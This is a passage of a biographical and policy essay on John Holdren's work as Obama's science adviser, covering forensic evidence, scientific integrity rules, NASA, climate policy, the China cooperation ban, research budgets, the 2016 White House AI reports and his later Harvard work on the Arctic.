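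Defence lawyers, meanwhile, had cited the report in court. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, keeps a database of the rulings, which are mixed. Most judges still admit fingerprint evidence. In 2019 a Pennsylvania appeals court quoted PCAST when it reversed a conviction because the trial judge had not held a hearing on bite-mark evidence. But a New Jersey court said the following year that no American court had excluded bite-mark evidence.

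The report had more effect on firearms cases, where many judges let examiners testify but limit what they can claim. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for federal judges, gives the example of a 2019 ruling in Washington, D.C., that let the examiner say only that the gun could not be ruled out as the source of a cartridge. More recently, prosecutors have won some of these arguments by citing black-box studies done since 2016, which PCAST had asked for.

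Judges are still arguing about it. Maryland's highest court voted four to three in 2023 to throw out convictions over a firearms examiner's testimony, but Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (2026) reports that a lower court has since refused to extend that ruling's benefit to a man convicted before it. Colorado's Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear two firearms cases, according to *Colo. Hight Court To Rule On Firearm Toolmark Admissibility* (Daley, 2026). In June, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a hearing on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable. *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static* (Pease, Strauss and Goff, 2026) calls the ruling a landmark.

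*Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* links the rise in judges' scepticism to the 2009 report and newer experiments as well as to PCAST. Under the official note to a 2023 change in the federal rules of evidence, judges should ask for a method's error rate where possible, and examiners using subjective methods should not claim complete certainty. This is close to what PCAST had wanted from the Justice Department.

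### Rules for government scientists

Holdren could act more directly when Obama told agencies to follow Holdren's guidance. In March 2009 Obama gave him 120 days to recommend ways of protecting government science from political interference, a common complaint under George W. Bush. Holdren issued his memorandum on 17 December 2010, about 17 months late. It barred public affairs officers from telling scientists to alter their findings. It also asked agencies to hire scientists on merit and to let them speak to reporters once they had coordinated with their supervisors and press offices. Each agency then had to write its own policy.

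Critics thought this was slow and weak. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that helps government whistleblowers, sued for documents that might explain the delay. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the memorandum but worried that it left too much to the agencies. Holdren said that writing principles to suit very different agencies had taken more work than expected. His explanation is plausible, but it does not address the complaint about weakness. An agency that wrote its own rules and investigated its own breaches could go easy on itself, and a press office that had to be consulted could simply be slow to reply.

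Holdren told Scientific American in July 2016 that nearly all departments and agencies had produced policies on integrity and openness, though he "would not argue that that job is finished" (*Obama's Top Scientist Talks Shrinking Budgets, Donald Trump and His Biggest Regret*). When the interviewer said reporters still found some agencies opaque, he defended keeping some internal discussions private, arguing that officials will not try out ideas if they expect to read about them in the news.

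President Biden strengthened the rules from 2021. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to rewrite them to meet what he called "gold standard science" and to put political appointees in charge of enforcing them. Until then, agencies were to return to the policies in force on 19 January 2021, many of which dated from Holdren's memorandum. Those policies now apply except where they conflict with the order. Critics fear that appointees will use the order to suppress findings they dislike, while supporters say it will make government research more transparent and easier to reproduce.

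Holdren's February 2013 memorandum on public access to research has fared better. About 65,000 people had signed a petition asking the White House to make taxpayer-funded research free to read, while journal publishers feared that libraries would stop paying for subscriptions. Holdren compromised by requiring every agency that spent more than $100 million a year on research to plan for free public access to the resulting papers, normally within 12 months of publication, and to improve access to the data behind them.

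In August 2022 Alondra Nelson, then running OSTP, replaced this policy with a stricter one that ended the 12-month delay and covered all agencies that fund research. The second Trump administration kept it, and NIH began applying it in July 2025, six months earlier than planned. The remaining dispute is largely about money, because many journals now charge authors to publish instead of charging readers.

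### NASA after the Augustine review

When Obama took office, NASA's Constellation programme was building rockets and a capsule to return astronauts to the Moon. A committee led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, reviewed the programme in 2009. Holdren told Scientific American that Constellation was years late, three to four times over budget and taking money from telescopes, robotic probes and Earth observation. Under the existing plan, NASA would have brought the International Space Station down into the ocean in 2016 to help pay for a rocket meant mainly to carry astronauts to the station.

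In 2010 the administration proposed cancelling Constellation, extending the space station's life and paying private companies to fly to it. It made Mars the long-term goal. Holdren saw little point in returning to the Moon's surface, because a base there would cost $60 billion to $80 billion and every ship leaving it for Mars would have to escape the Moon's gravity. He preferred a base in orbit near the Moon, where astronauts would study a piece of an asteroid brought by a robotic craft.

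Neil Armstrong and two other Apollo commanders publicly attacked the cancellation, and many members of Congress wanted to keep the big rockets. In a compromise, the White House accepted more spending on a heavy rocket and the Orion capsule than it wanted, and got money for Earth observation and new technology.

The commercial part turned out well. SpaceX has flown astronauts to the station since 2020, and the station is still in use. Holdren lost the argument about the Moon when Trump made it NASA's next destination again in 2017 and dropped the asteroid mission. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon in Orion, launched by the rocket that Congress had insisted on. The rocket's cost remains a problem. In 2025 the White House proposed retiring the rocket and Orion after the next flight after that, and Congress responded with money to keep them going.

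### Climate policy without Congress

Obama wanted Congress to limit greenhouse gases by law. The House passed a bill in 2009, but the Senate gave up on it in July 2010. Holdren would not reveal what he had told the president about the bill. The administration then used its existing powers, chiefly under the Clean Air Act, and set stricter limits for cars, trucks and appliances. In March 2013, PCAST sent Obama a short letter on climate policy for his second term. Obama announced a Climate Action Plan three months later, and in 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power stations.

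These rules helped American diplomats show other countries that the United States was acting. In 2014 China agreed that its emissions would peak by around 2030, and Holdren thought that deal made the Paris agreement of December 2015 possible. He said the Americans working on the Paris agreement were surprised to get so much of what they wanted.

Republicans in Congress were hostile. At a House Science Committee hearing in September 2014, members argued that the power-station rules would raise electricity bills and barely affect global temperatures. One asked how melting ice could raise sea levels when melting ice cubes do not make a glass overflow. Holdren explained that the ice that matters most sits on land, so its meltwater adds to the ocean. *The Daily Show* made a ten-minute comedy segment about the hearing.

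The objection about temperature was better than the one about ice cubes, because one country's power stations make little difference alone. The case for the rules therefore depended on persuading other countries to act. Holdren attributed Republican opposition to rivalry with Al Gore and fear of regulation. He also pointed out that someone who dislikes regulation can accept the science and support a carbon tax instead.

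The next president could undo executive action. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before it took effect, and ruled in 2022 that the EPA had lacked the authority to use the plan's central method. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards that relied on it. Opponents are challenging the repeal in court.

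Yet American power companies had met the plan's 2030 emissions target by 2019 without it, mainly because gas, wind and solar power had become cheaper than coal. Holdren had cited the same reason in December 2016 when he predicted that coal would not come back. The plan therefore seems to have mattered less than both its supporters and its opponents believed.

### The ban on working with China

In April 2011 Congress barred OSTP and NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically authorised it. Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who wrote the ban and chaired the House panel that controlled OSTP's budget, objected to China's spying and its treatment of dissidents. Holdren still took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington the next month, maintaining that Congress could not stop the president from using his science adviser for diplomacy.

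The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed in September 2011. Its lawyers reasoned that the Constitution lets the president choose who speaks for him abroad, and that Congress cannot take this power away by attaching conditions to a budget. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, disagreed. It treated the ban as valid law, since no court had struck it down, and found that OSTP had broken it by spending about $3,500 on the talks.

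No court settled the dispute between the Justice Department and the auditors. The Justice Department's argument about diplomacy was reasonable, but so was the auditors' argument that Congress loses much of its control over money if officials may ignore any spending limit they consider unconstitutional. Congress responded by cutting OSTP's 2012 budget by about a third.

Later versions of the ban allowed contacts with China if OSTP first certified to Congress that the contacts would not give China sensitive technology, and Congress has kept renewing the restriction. Holdren continued to meet his Chinese counterpart, and was about to leave for talks in China when he gave his July 2016 interview. Even Wolf told Holdren at a hearing that he would be happy to see the two countries cooperate on brain research.

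### Budgets and a wrong forecast

Holdren said in that interview that his greatest regret was that "we have not been able to do better on the budgets". NIH was funding about 17 percent of the research proposals it received, while its director thought half deserved money. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the good proposals went unfunded. Obama had wanted government and industry together to spend 3 percent of national income on research, but they were spending about 2.8 percent.

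Holdren blamed this on the limits Congress had put on spending, not on the administration. That is mostly fair, although Obama had signed the 2011 law that set those limits, during a standoff in which the government might otherwise have defaulted on its debts. Holdren also admitted he had no strategy to pass on to his successor. He had been pressing for more research money since the Clinton panels, and working in the White House had not solved the problem.

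He was more hopeful about the Paris agreement. Donald Trump had said during the campaign that it would let foreign bureaucrats decide how Americans used energy. Holdren told Scientific American that this was far from true and that Trump, if he won, would find this out and then "stick with the Paris agreement", as any new president probably would.

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Holdren had correctly described the agreement as letting each country set its own target, but he assumed that Trump opposed it because he misunderstood it, and that better information would change his mind. Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office, and it took effect in January 2026.

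## Artificial intelligence in 2016 and the return to Harvard

Holdren's office took up artificial intelligence late in Obama's presidency. For most of the presidency, his staff worked on a related subject, the huge collections of personal data that companies and government agencies were learning to mine. In January 2014 Obama asked for a review, which his senior aide John Podesta led. Holdren sat on Podesta's group as co-chair of PCAST, which was writing a separate, more technical study. Both reports came out that May.

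PCAST advised the government to focus more on how people use data and less on how they collect it. Removing names from records gives people weak protection, because software can often identify them by matching the records against others. Podesta's group warned that automated decisions could let discrimination back into housing, credit and hiring.

In December 2016, Holdren told Scientific American that "there are benefits from big data that justify taking some risks". He was talking mainly about medicine, where researchers hoped to compare the genes and treatments of a million volunteers. He conceded that better technology might make it possible to identify patients in supposedly anonymous data.

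### How the AI initiative began

The slides for Holdren's talk of 14 April 2016 list more than two dozen Obama initiatives, including one on pollinators, and an unfinished agenda that ranges from clean energy to dangerous asteroids. The initiatives include big data and supercomputing, but AI is on neither list.

Nineteen days later, on 3 May, Ed Felten announced four public workshops on AI and a new subcommittee of the NSTC, the coordinating council that Holdren chaired. Felten was a Princeton computer scientist serving as deputy US chief technology officer. In the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), he promised a public report by the end of the year. The workshops ran from late May to early July. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) lists their subjects as law in Seattle,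 social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and near-term social and economic effects in New York. The organisers later added a fifth event.

Felten explained the timing in Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017). Companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important thing they worked on. Researchers were reporting that machines could now do things, such as recognising images, that had seemed far off 15 or 20 years earlier. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had been warning publicly that people might one day lose control of a superhuman machine. Felten recalled "an institutional sense that we need to look into this". He does not mention Holdren in this account.

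Felten called himself the initiative's "quarterback". He co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and policy adviser Terah Lyons was its executive secretary. Felten's boss was Megan Smith, the chief technology officer. Her office was part of OSTP, but she held the same White House rank as Holdren and, according to *Princeton at the White House*, reported directly to the president. Tom Kalil, who had put together the BRAIN Initiative, ran OSTP's technology and innovation division but is not listed as an officer of the subcommittee.

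In June OSTP asked the public for comments. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September.

### What the October report advised

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 12 October 2016, together with a plan for federally funded AI research. The report distinguishes narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as playing a game, translating or recognising images. General AI would be a future system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

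Most of the advice concerns Narrow AI, and it is cautious about new rules. If a regulator already covers a risk, officials should first check whether its existing rules are good enough, and adapt them if not. Agencies would need to hire people who understand the technology.

About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a company has to test a self-driving car over an enormous distance before anyone can tell whether it is safer than a human driver. The rare situations that kill people may also hardly appear in the car's training data. The council therefore wanted the Transportation Department to help companies share safety data.

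The council also wanted more money for basic research. The government was spending about $1.2 billion a year on unclassified AI work. The council argued that companies neglect research whose benefits go mostly to others, the same case Holdren's energy panel had made to Clinton in 1997.

### The same policy either way

The council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report, also thought that fears of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the right policies for the near to medium term "are almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. It said governments should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems they already have and fund some research on the longer-term ones.

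This is a good argument for many measures. Better computer security and more thorough testing are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives, so an official can support them without settling how likely the danger is.

But the argument fails for any precaution that costs something now and helps only if the danger is real. Suppose the danger has probability p, and a measure costs C and would prevent harm worth B if the danger is real. The measure is worth taking when p × B is greater than C, so the official still has to estimate p.

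Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a measure of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend). Some of that work would be useful even if the larger danger were imaginary, but a company that thought so would have much less reason to delay.

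The committee was also vague about how much to spend. Someone who expects superintelligence in 15 years would spend far more on controlling it than someone who expects it in 150, and both could say they were following the report.

In the committee's defence, it is hard to name an expensive precaution that the government clearly should have taken in 2016. If General AI was decades away, waiting would do little harm. Obama reasoned similarly in a *Wired* interview that autumn, saying he wanted people to watch for signs of general intelligence so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out". The advice therefore depended on a forecast, although the committee presented it as sound whether or not the fears came true.

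The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies how to keep superhuman AI under control, liked the report. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* calls the result "very promising", welcomes the support for long-term research, and quotes the passage on current policy without objecting. MIRI was probably easy to please because in 2016 it was asking the government mainly for research and better-trained scientists.

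Some respondents to OSTP's request for comments wanted firmer action. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, noted that software can make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor. He suggested that the government consider limits on speed and scale in some settings, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example. He also said most AI researchers doubted the warnings about superintelligence. His proposal meets the committee's own test, because a limit on trading software would be useful now and might be useful later.

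By contrast, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody could measure. Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI was inadvisable, and the report's advice to adapt existing rules is close to their view.

### The 20-year forecast

In the cover letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or by October 2036. The report itself cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave General AI at least an even chance by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" only four years earlier.

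The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. It had some reason to be sceptical, since AI researchers had often been too optimistic, and one review cited in the report found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin flip. But that record is an equally good reason to distrust a confident forecast that something will not happen within 20 years.

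Halfway through its term, the forecast looks much too confident. Researchers had told the council about signs that might show General AI was getting closer. One was a single method that could do work that used to require several. Another was transfer learning, such as a model using what it learned from translating English into Spanish to write poetry in Russian. Ordinary chatbots now do this sort of thing. A third sign, a robot that could clean a house as well as a person, has not yet appeared. In November 2026, Robohub noted that a new report from AI100, Stanford's long-running study of the field, lists AI in physical bodies among the open grand challenges.

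AI has also far surpassed most human experts in some subjects. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI. Understanding AI reported this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

The report's definition is demanding, though, because it covers every kind of mental task. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave AI models questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if they answered it correctly on every try and in every slightly changed version. By the report's definition, General AI had not arrived by December 2026. The forecast could still come true, but "very unlikely" is no longer a reasonable estimate for 2036.

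Washington has also moved away from the report's advice. The committee had said that worries about superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". Ten years later the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The Commerce Department has a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) describes concern about the centre's independence after the White House asked officials there to report informally to one of its own offices. The names show that superintelligence has moved to the centre of policy, though they do not prove that anyone in charge fears losing control of AI.

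### The report on jobs

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed on 20 December. Holdren signed its opening letter with Smith and the heads of three White House economic and domestic policy offices. The letter repeated the 20-year forecast from ten weeks earlier but changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely" without explanation.

Researchers' estimates of the share of jobs threatened by automation over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. Much of the gap arose because the higher figure came from treating whole occupations as open to automation. The lower one came from assessing tasks separately, and most jobs include some tasks that machines do badly.

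For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses already destroyed about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and new jobs more than replaced them. Even the 47 percent, spread evenly over ten years, would come to about 1.2 percent a quarter. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because according to the report the losses would fall mainly on lower-paid and less-educated workers, and a laid-off driver may not be able to take the new jobs that appear elsewhere. The report recommended developing AI further, spending more on education and training, and strengthening support for people who lose work, for instance with insurance against a drop in wages.

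Lyons, who co-wrote the report, told Nextgov in *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017) that her team had meant it as a "layup", or easy shot, for the incoming administration. By March 2017 she saw little sign that the new White House was acting on it.

### What Holdren himself has said about AI

The two letters are weak evidence of what Holdren thought. Office heads routinely sign reports their staff write, and Felten's group did most of this work. AI does not come up in Holdren's published interviews from July and December 2016, although the interviewers chose the questions.

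In 2017, the Harvard Kennedy School asked him to name the administration's greatest achievements in science and technology. He named brain research, cancer, manufacturing, the oceans and much else, but not AI. No personal statement by him about AI has come to light from then or since, so it is safer to treat "very unlikely" as his office's forecast than as his own conviction.

The closest he came was a remark about gene editing in his July interview with *Nature*, reprinted in *Scientific American*. He said that controlling a technology so widely available and so easy to use is very different from controlling nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether he would say the same of AI.

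### Back at Harvard

Holdren returned to the Kennedy School in February 2017 as professor of environmental policy. He and the geologist Dan Schrag became co-directors of the programme on science, technology and public policy that Holdren had run before he joined the government.

In the same 2017 interview, Holdren said Trump's proposed budget "would be a disaster" for American leadership in science. Trump had promised lower taxes, more money for defence, a trillion dollars for infrastructure and no cuts to Social Security or Medicare. Holdren pointed out that any cuts would therefore have to come from the rest of the budget, including basic research, clean energy and the satellites that weather forecasters depend on. He feared that even medical research would suffer.

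The arithmetic was right, but Holdren underestimated Congress, which rejected most of the cuts and raised NIH's budget in every year of Trump's first term. His complaint about empty posts was better founded, since OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. *Former Obama Science Adviser John Holdren on the White House Science Office* (Mervis, 2017) describes him as troubled by what had happened to the office.

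He was less cheerful about climate than he had been in office. He told the Kennedy School that the Paris agreement was "only a down payment" and that the world should have reached it in 1990. He also returned to population, the subject of his earliest papers. He said that emissions would be easier to cut if the world's population ended up near the low end of the United Nations projections, but that political sensitivities kept people from saying so. He now proposed raising the status of women and improving the services available to them, which is much gentler than what he wrote in the 1970s.

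Much of his later work has been on the Arctic. Harvard launched its Arctic Initiative in 2017, and Holdren described it in an interview with Farrar (2026), *The Arctic Is Changing. What Does It Mean for Geopolitics?* The initiative's researchers study thawing permafrost, Arctic Ocean management, climate adaptation, and governance and diplomacy, and they train younger specialists.

Thawing permafrost has effects far beyond the region. Microbes break down the plant remains in the thawed ground and release carbon dioxide and methane, which add to the warming that caused the thaw. Within the region, the thaw also makes roads and buildings sink.

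About half of the Arctic's roughly four million inhabitants live in Russia, so scientists cannot study the region properly without Russian data. Holdren said the eight Arctic countries had cooperated well on science, marine safety and fisheries, but "that has now changed." The other seven countries suspended most joint work with Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Holdren met Soviet scientists through Pugwash during the Cold War, but private meetings cannot replace years of measurements from Siberia.

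Holdren gave up his regular Harvard chairs at the end of June 2021. A CV from the Harvard Kennedy School lists him from that July as a research professor there and an emeritus professor in the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. He also advises the president of the Woodwell Climate Research Center, which he once led, according to his Harvard Kennedy School profile. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, he spoke at a rally for science in Woods Hole (photograph in Geist, 2025, *American Institute of Physics honors Falmouth scientist for policy work*).

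That December he won the 2026 Karl Taylor Compton Medal, a $10,000 award that the American Institute of Physics gives every two years for statesmanship in science. Harvard University's *Congratulations to John Holdren* (2025) cites his work in engaging the public and promoting sound policies and international agreements. In the announcement, *John Holdren Awarded 2026 AIP Karl Compton Medal* (AlphaGalileo), he warned against undermining the role science has played for 75 years in the country's economy, health, environment and security.

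In September 2026 Farrar described him as a research professor at the Kennedy School, where he was still co-directing the science-policy programme.
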